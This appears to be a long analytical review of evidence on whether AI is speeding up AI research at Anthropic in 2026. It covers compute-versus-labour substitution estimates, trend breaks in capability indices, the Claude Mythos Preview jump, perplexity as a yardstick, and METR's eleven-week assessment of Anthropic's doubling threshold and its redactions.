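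The main attempt to settle this with data gave two opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, then computing power and employees are good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 this way, which implies that fast researchers could largely make up for scarce computing power.

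Their other estimate assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. There were only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power over time, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run stays constant. The second estimate is meant to measure the effect of that number, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

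How much the elasticity matters depends on the size of the uplift. The next table applies the formula from Whitfill and Wu to a company with constant computing power, giving labour and computing power equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed at 4× uplift | Research speed at 40× uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3× | 15× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0× | 6.3× |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 2.0× |
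| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |

At an uplift of 4×, elasticities of 1 and 2.58 give nearly the same research speed, so a company could hardly use its own data to tell which is right. At 40×, the two speeds differ by more than a factor of two, and with an elasticity of 0.5, nearly all of the extra uplift is wasted. A formula that fits the early speed-up well can therefore be very wrong for much faster researchers. Greenblatt trusts his own version only for increases of less than about 30×.

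METR's assessment provides newer evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of overall progress caused by more labour, without faster growth in computing power, rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. The table supports this, because such a doubling needs research to go about 2.5 times as fast, and with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research could never go more than twice as fast, however large the uplift. Davidson adds that computing power could still become the limit at higher levels of uplift, which he always considered the most plausible form of the bottleneck argument.

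The inference assumes that Anthropic's computing power for research did not accelerate as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, since faster researchers can make better use of it. Using Greenblatt's formula, he calculates that if computing power for research grew in proportion to the uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

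The effect on the required uplift is just as large. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3× if computing power is unchanged. If computing power for experiments also rises to 2.5 times what it would otherwise have been, an uplift of 2.5× is enough, which is below Kwa's estimate for mid-2026. But Tadepalli's argument is based on Anthropic's incentive to buy more computing power, which doesn't establish how much the company obtained. AI labour also needs chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so agents increasingly use machines that could otherwise run experiments.

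Computing power for training could also limit progress, because some better algorithms only help in larger training runs. If much of past progress came from such algorithms, faster researchers would soon run out of improvements that work at the current scale. GovAI notes that existing estimates of the returns to research come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that computing power for experiments could hold progress back, but leaves this out of its theoretical model.

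Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive and propose several ways to improve it, including looking at what companies spend. If a company divides its budget efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its exponent in the production function. An earlier estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If that share held for research as a whole, labour's exponent would be one third, and doubling overall progress would take an uplift of almost 16×, three times Greenblatt's main figure. But the share is uncertain, and it reflects a company's own judgement of what chips and staff are worth, which may be wrong.

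The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, although a company could vary AI labour instead of moving people between teams. The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If they expect little from either alone but a lot from both, computing power is close to a hard limit. If they expect doubling the researchers alone to achieve nearly as much as doubling both, computing power is not close to a hard limit. Managers can misjudge this, just as developers misjudge their own speed, but their answers would at least replace an assumed exponent with an estimate from people who allocate the chips.

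## Reading acceleration from benchmark trends, December 2025 to December 2026

The formulas that convert researcher uplift into overall progress depend on exponents that nobody has measured well. Benchmark trends don't require these exponents because they directly measure how fast models gain capability, whatever mix of staff and chips produced the gains. But most benchmarks saturate within a few years, and some within months, so tracking a trend requires a scale that lasts longer.

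### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale by joining many benchmarks together. The idea resembles chess ratings, which can rank two players who have never met because both have played some of the same opponents. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

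A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above that level scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. A model five units above scores only about one percentage point more than a model four units above, and noise can easily hide that difference. A harder benchmark can then separate them more clearly, because the same two models might score 27% and 50% on it.

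Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force the trend over time to be a straight line. The best models nevertheless improved fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same method but adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, explains that not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. Scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that he could not get a clear account of how they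 differ. His best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the ECI.

A single score hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The units also have no natural size, so a rise from 130 to 140 equals a rise from 150 to 160 only under the formula's assumptions. Scores are least certain at the top of the scale, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. If so, a model that begins to solve them may get too high a score, which would make the trend seem to bend upward at its newest end.

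### Estimating a change of slope

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a bend by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here t is time and T is the breakpoint. The slope is b before T and b + c after it, so the acceleration is (b + c)/b. Epoch AI started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and chose the one with the smallest errors.

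The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. Progress rose from 8.3 points a year before the break to 15.5 after it, an acceleration of 1.85×. To see how much the result depended on particular models, Epoch AI repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data. The 90% interval for the acceleration ran from 1.3× to 3.1×, and the breakpoint could have been as early as March 2023 or as late as August 2024. Twenty months after the likely break, the method still could not distinguish a modest speed-up from a tripling, even with data from the whole industry.

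Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly a similar method would detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up at once, detection took two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Suppose that 10 of every 100 periods contain a real doubling and the method detects all of them. It would also flag about 34 of the other 90 periods, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

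When applied to the real data, the method detected a break in April 2024 and an acceleration of 1.95×. That was just under the preset alarm level of 2×, so the clearest acceleration in the record would not have counted as one.

### What sped up in 2024

A bend in the trend doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Because a flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, Epoch AI fitted each curve only to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months.

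Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so the label "reasoning" covers several causes.

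WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its data best throughout. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and companies had not focused their training on that kind of work. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend might have been hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

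AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have done much of the research behind this acceleration. The slope roughly doubled anyway, because people had found a better way to train models. An evaluator who sees another doubling therefore needs separate evidence that AI caused it.

The measured acceleration also depends on whether the baseline comes from before or after the 2024 break. A company improving by 30 points a year has doubled the later rate but more than tripled the earlier one. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly, which avoids the larger multiple.

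### How long a doubling takes to show

The simulations drew on models from all companies, with 60 a year in a typical run. A single company finishes far fewer. Suppose that its index rises 15 points a year, that its models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and that it finishes one every two months. (Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, from 151.5 to 158.4, suggests a similar amount of scatter.) One day the slope doubles to 30 points a year. The uncertainty of the new slope is

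standard error = s / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the scatter, tᵢ are the dates of the models since the change, in years, and t̄ is their average. Three models give a standard error of 10.6 points a year and a 95% margin of about 21, which is more than the 15 points that the evaluator is trying to detect. A fourth model reduces the margin to 13. Four models at two-month intervals span six months, so that is how long the doubling takes to stand out.

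Random scatter puts the estimate below the true slope about as often as above it, so even after four models, a doubling would pass the test only about 60% of the time. An evaluator who wants to detect it at least 80% of the time needs a fifth model, and smaller accelerations take much longer to detect.

| New slope | Models until it stands out | Time | Models for at least 4 chances in 5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
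| 2× | 4 | 6 months | 5 | 8 months |
| 1.5× | 6 | 10 months | 8 | 14 months |
| 1.3× | 9 | 16 months | 11 | 20 months |

These times are optimistic because they apply only when the old slope and the date of the change are known. An evaluator who has to estimate the old slope needs more data. One who picks the date after looking at the scores will also see more false alarms.

The table covers only the time after the first faster-improving model exists. Before that, the company has to build the results of its faster research into a model, and the largest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates cited in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). Outsiders then have to wait for a release. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, points out that charts Anthropic published on 4 December included internal models from August, September and November that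 it had still not released, and that the November one was far above its best public model.

If a model takes four months to build and is released three months after completion, the company could detect a doubling of its research pace after ten months and the public after thirteen. The public would need almost two years to detect a 1.3× acceleration. In the thirteen months before the public could detect the doubling, the company's researchers would have done work that would have taken 26 months at the old pace.

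### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026. Its AECI trend had been roughly straight until Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the line. In the model's system card, Anthropic estimated the change in slope with two different breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86× |
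| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28× |

Moving the breakpoint by one model, about ten weeks, more than doubled the estimated acceleration. The higher estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. If scores scatter by 2.5 points, the slope between two models released two months apart has a margin of error of about 42 points a year. Because one estimate was below a doubling of the rate of progress and the other was far above it, the slope did not show whether the rate had doubled.

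Anthropic instead relied on evidence about what caused the gains. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and the people involved confirmed in interviews that the advances came without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the research details were commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

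The interviews deserve some weight, because developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI had helped them, and a similar error here would have led staff to give AI too much credit. But a person can come up with an idea while AI writes the code that tests it. If agents let a team try ten ideas in the time three used to take, AI would have sped up the discovery, even though staff could truthfully credit a person with the idea that worked.

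Anthropic also argued that any AI that had helped create Mythos Preview must have been an earlier, weaker model, so even an acceleration caused by AI would not implicate the model under assessment. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, replied that this gets the inference backward, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce an even larger one. He called the error a minor to moderate problem with the assessment. His reply applies only if AI did cause part of the jump, but in that case it is right, since the assessment was meant to judge what would happen once staff used Mythos Preview in their research.

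Todd thought AI help was too small to explain the jump. He estimated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, far more than Greenblatt's low estimate of researcher uplift could produce. He thought it more plausible that the score was a fluke, that Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index, or that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power.

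Later models can help to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This is consistent with a jump caused by Mythos Preview's size, though nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its successor. By autumn, with more data points, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9× on the AECI. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data quite well, but that a jump alone did not. The choice between these two descriptions matters more for forecasting than for describing past progress, because only the slope carries over to future models.

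### Naam's reading of the public data

Ramez Naam, whose comparison of benchmarks with real work suggested that time horizons greatly overstate what AI does inside companies, also doubts the acceleration. In April he converted Mythos Preview's AECI score to the public scale and found it close to the industry trend. Todd first took this as a second measurement that contradicted Anthropic's, but a reader pointed out that both charts used the same AECI data. Naam had compared the model with the best from every company, whereas Anthropic had compared it only with its own earlier models. A company that is catching up can be above its own trend while still being on the industry's.

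Todd also passed on a report that Anthropic had set the scale incorrectly by giving 130 points to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than the original from June. The error would make the newest scores too high. But it would stretch the whole scale, multiplying the old and new slopes by the same factor, so it can't create an acceleration.

In September, Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop between better AI and faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons include that progress keeps requiring exponentially more resources and that the data show no sign of acceleration. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change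 his mind.

Most of this argument is compatible with Anthropic having crossed its threshold. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the rate of progress for a year or two, as long as staff and computing power keep growing, and the policy's threshold requires only a doubling. The absence of acceleration in public data is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one company is six points behind the leaders and starts to gain 30 points a year while they gain 15. It needs almost five months to catch up, and until then the industry's record scores keep rising at the same rate. The public data also excluded the unreleased models of late 2026.

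### Computing power as a rival cause

Steady growth in computing power produces a steady benchmark trend. A company has to scale up its training runs faster than usual to accelerate the trend, and the Mythos Preview jump may be an example. Todd notes that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests it was about five times as large.

Ho and colleagues estimated from three families of open models that capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. At that rate, five times the compute would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, which is about half a year of progress at the frontier's normal rate of 0.55 units a year. That is more than the four extra months that Todd's estimate implies, so the jump can be explained without a speed-up of research. The calculation is only suggestive, because the models in those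 families were much smaller than Mythos Preview and price is a poor guide to training compute. Extra compute also explains only a single jump, since Anthropic could not multiply its training compute by five every two months.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had usually assumed more. In April, Greenblatt had guessed about 10^27 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may be an exception, so Kaplan's figure doesn't settle what caused that model's jump, but it does make it harder to attribute a whole year of faster progress to larger training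 runs.

If Kaplan is right, faster research also matters more than the earlier formulas assumed. If algorithms account for nine tenths of progress rather than Greenblatt's two thirds, the researcher uplift needed for a doubling falls from 5.3× to 3.9×. But Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, and the training figures don't show how much computing power went into experiments.

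### New methods as a rival cause

A new training method can steepen the trend for a year or more, as reasoning models did in 2024. In November 2026, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's acceleration might be that same change arriving late. The industry's break in 2024 came from OpenAI, which sped up, overtook the others and then set most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025. That break was about as large as OpenAI's and is visible in the public ECI without any internal models. If AI agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, nostalgebraist would expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once.

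The late arrival of an old method is a serious alternative explanation because it needs no new kind of cause and accounts for both the size of Anthropic's break and its delay. The timing is a weakness, though. Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation requires that the company scaled up its reinforcement learning only much later. It would become more likely if Anthropic's records showed that computing power for reinforcement learning rose sharply in the months before the break.

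The overall speed of algorithmic progress is too uncertain to separate AI's contribution from everything else. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but estimates for different model families ranged from almost no reduction to a fiftyfold one. In September 2026, Patel and Han tried to measure progress more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, by training small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient.

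Together this comes to about 44×, or 1.9× a year, far below the sixfold estimate. The experiments were small and left out everything after the first stage of training, which may explain the difference. They do suggest looking for AI's contribution in collecting, filtering and rewriting data, which is laborious work that a company can hand to agents. A record of whether people or agents did this work would be better evidence than a bend in a capability index.

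### Tuning to benchmarks

Companies know which benchmarks people watch and may train their models to do well on them. The resulting advantage looks like acceleration only if it grows over time, as with errors in repeated surveys.

Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which companies report their results with ten on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, but random groupings of benchmarks could easily produce a difference that large. Even if the difference was a real effect of tuning and arose entirely within one year, it would have raised the yearly gain only from 0.55 to 0.67 units, an apparent acceleration of 1.2×, which is too small to explain a doubling.

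The test used only public benchmarks, with data up to November 2025. Outsiders can't repeat it for the AECI because they don't have Anthropic's internal benchmarks. When staff build a benchmark for a skill they are trying to improve, their models can improve faster on it than on other work, even if nobody cheats. Anthropic could check for this by calculating the AECI twice, once with all its benchmarks and once with only those its training teams have never seen.

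### Perplexity as a second yardstick

A measure that doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks would help settle such disputes. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants companies to compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the pretraining loss, which they measure after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning.

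OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on text from its codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the data and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

The LessWrong writer gw thinks that ordinary causes explain most of this. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then also use computing power that had built up in the meantime. At the new pace, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, compared with more than five years at the old pace. Two years of delayed research at the old pace would account for 0.044 of that. For gw's explanation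 to hold, the extra computing power must have produced large gains, or the backlog of research must have been worth much more than the old trend suggests. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing each model's training compute.

The ECI shows no comparable break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on 5 December to explain this. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better may not score proportionally better on benchmarks.

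Kaplan's post of 4 December gives examples of the opposite mismatch, in which capability rose while the loss barely changed. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same text-prediction loss, but their benchmark scores differ by 22 points, or about a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. An evaluator tracking only loss would have missed most of the acceleration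 that followed reasoning models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, the ECI still rose 52% as fast as it did for open-weight reasoning models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds at the leading companies, about half of their progress does not show up in the loss.

Kaplan also objects to using perplexity as a limit because a company can shift it by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and because the limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Since each company tests on its own code, only the slopes of the losses are comparable between companies, not the losses themselves. Kaplan would combine measures including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

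## The Anthropic assessments and the threshold decision, August to November 2026

Anthropic's policy requires it to use measurements like these to decide whether AI has doubled its rate of progress. Its answer changed from no in August 2026 to yes in November. In between, METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, which meant describing its main risks to investors.

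### The August risk report

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July 2026. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less sure of this than before, because its most concrete tests of research ability had begun to saturate. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

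In May, METR had recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, because the February report had relied mostly on a staff survey. The August report included some, and Anthropic concluded that they pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

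If AI was a key factor in sustaining the pace, the threshold's causal condition was probably nearly met, so Anthropic's "no" depended mainly on the size of the acceleration. Readers of the public version of the report would have concluded that the company was below its threshold, but the private version showed a close call. Its central estimate was just below 2×, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

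Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credited the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose, presuming that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic could have left out worse than the sentence about exceeding a factor of 2, but that sentence bore directly on whether the company had reached its own threshold.

### METR's review of the August report

METR read the private version during its wider investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, meant to be crossed well before a company's models become dangerous.

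Brinsa reports that METR also used the private figures to calculate the acceleration behind one of the leading indicators, and got 1.97×. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as roughly 2× rather than less than 2×. The criticism is fair, because on an index that used to rise 15 points a year, 1.97× and 2× differ by less than half a point a year, and nobody can measure Anthropic's progress that precisely. The public wording was true of the central estimate, but the real figure could easily have been above 2×.

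Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless lean towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Someone who saw a 40% chance that it had would lean the same way and still call a crossing plausible. The company has to give a yes-or-no answer despite this uncertainty, so it must choose between the risk of starting extra safety work before it is needed and the risk of losing time for that work. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four more months to reach that conclusion.

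### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The wider investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it reviewed, which also includes metrics for the separate stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

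Outsiders had never had this much access to a company's data on the subject, but their access was limited. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. For the strongest models, METR therefore relied largely on Anthropic's own results. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

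METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged pressure not to criticise a company's redactions, because companies may then give it less access in future.

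### About twice the earlier pace

METR published its conclusions on 5 November, together with the review. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and an answer that someone can check. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3× or 3×. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

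The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Time for what used to be a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) | 6.3 months (4.3 to 8) |
| AECI, across other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× | 4.1 to 10.9 months |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4× | 8.6 months |
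| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise | 6 months (4 to 9.2) |

The 95% interval shows only how much random scatter in the scores could change the result under one method of analysis. The choice of method affected the result at least as much. A result of 1.1× would mean that Anthropic had barely accelerated.

The main estimate is nevertheless close to Anthropic's lower April estimate of 1.86×. dprkay reads METR's new trend as about 29 points a year, almost the same as the 28.8 behind that April estimate. Adding seven months of models barely changed the lower April estimate and made it much more believable.

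Estimates also rose as Anthropic added models. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5× or more, and the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones, put it at about 1.7×. METR's 1.9× included further internal models. Based on public models alone, someone could still argue that the pace jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out, but dprkay showed that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration still fits.

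dprkay noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public models and infers that they are different versions of the same underlying models. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If dprkay is right, the two versions in a pair should not count as independent measurements, because whatever made one unusually good probably helped the other too.

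METR offers two explanations for why the estimate fell to 1.4× when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the contrast with its recent ones. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing them on the same scale understates its progress. If the earlier figures were too low, Anthropic was probably well short of the threshold of a doubling, but if other developers tune more heavily, the 1.9× estimate would largely hold.

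The choice of baseline could also determine which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. METR lists an unusually slow period before October 2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high, and Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace, not an average one. But AI was already helping during METR's baseline period, which would make the estimate too low. Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains of 20% for the summer of 2024 and 50% for the summer of 2025. If those gains were real researcher uplift, Greenblatt's formula implies that AI had already raised the baseline by about a tenth on average. Removing that help raises the estimate from 1.9× to 2.1×. Staff probably overstated their gains, so the true correction may be much smaller, but about 5% would be enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

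The index and the threshold also cover different things. Anthropic's policy refers to the aggregate capabilities of its models, while the AECI mostly reflects tasks with checkable answers. METR is uncertain how closely progress on such tasks tracks real-world ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less reliable. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues reported the same problem with public models, writing in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

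### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is moving at 2× its old pace and the 80% refers to the extra speed, AI adds 0.8 of the old pace, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2×. By Greenblatt's formula, adding that 0.8 requires a researcher uplift of about 4×, the figure staff had reported for Mythos Preview in April.

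METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. The models of that time were too weak to explain a doubling. Even if the 50% productivity gain that staff reported in August 2025 was accurate, it would have sped up overall progress by only about a sixth. Something else must have caused most of the increase, possibly a new training method.

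The cause of a speedup can change while the pace stays the same. Suppose that in late 2025 a new method adds 0.8 times a company's old pace and AI adds 0.2 times. Over the following year, the method's easy gains run out and AI becomes more useful, until AI adds 0.8 and the method adds 0.2. The company progresses at twice its old pace throughout, and its benchmark scores follow a single straight line. The AECI therefore contains almost no information about AI's share of the speedup, and METR must have based its 80% on other evidence.

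Most of that evidence is not public. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is behind most of the acceleration. In the published findings, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes one of the main alternative explanations. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". So if AI causes 80% of the acceleration, it must do so mainly by helping people work faster.

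Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once computing power for experiments is counted. METR's finding about training compute does not refute this, because a company can expand its computing power for experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. A check of how Anthropic allocates its computing power might have helped, but Anthropic dropped the one METR had planned.

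Part of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic buys more chips for experiments because AI has made its researchers fast enough to use them, the resulting progress could be credited to the chips or to AI. Crediting AI makes sense when predicting what happens next, since better AI will prompt more purchases. But the chips have to be counted separately when deciding whether a limit on them would slow the company down, and Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict chips.

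The threshold requires far less than 80%, and a share of 40% might count as substantial. It also requires that further acceleration seem likely. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the possible bottlenecks.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR was free to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR states at the top of the assessment that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep out confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

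METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had seen the following kinds of evidence but could not describe them publicly:

- key intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving
- details of possible bottlenecks
- forecasts of how future models would score

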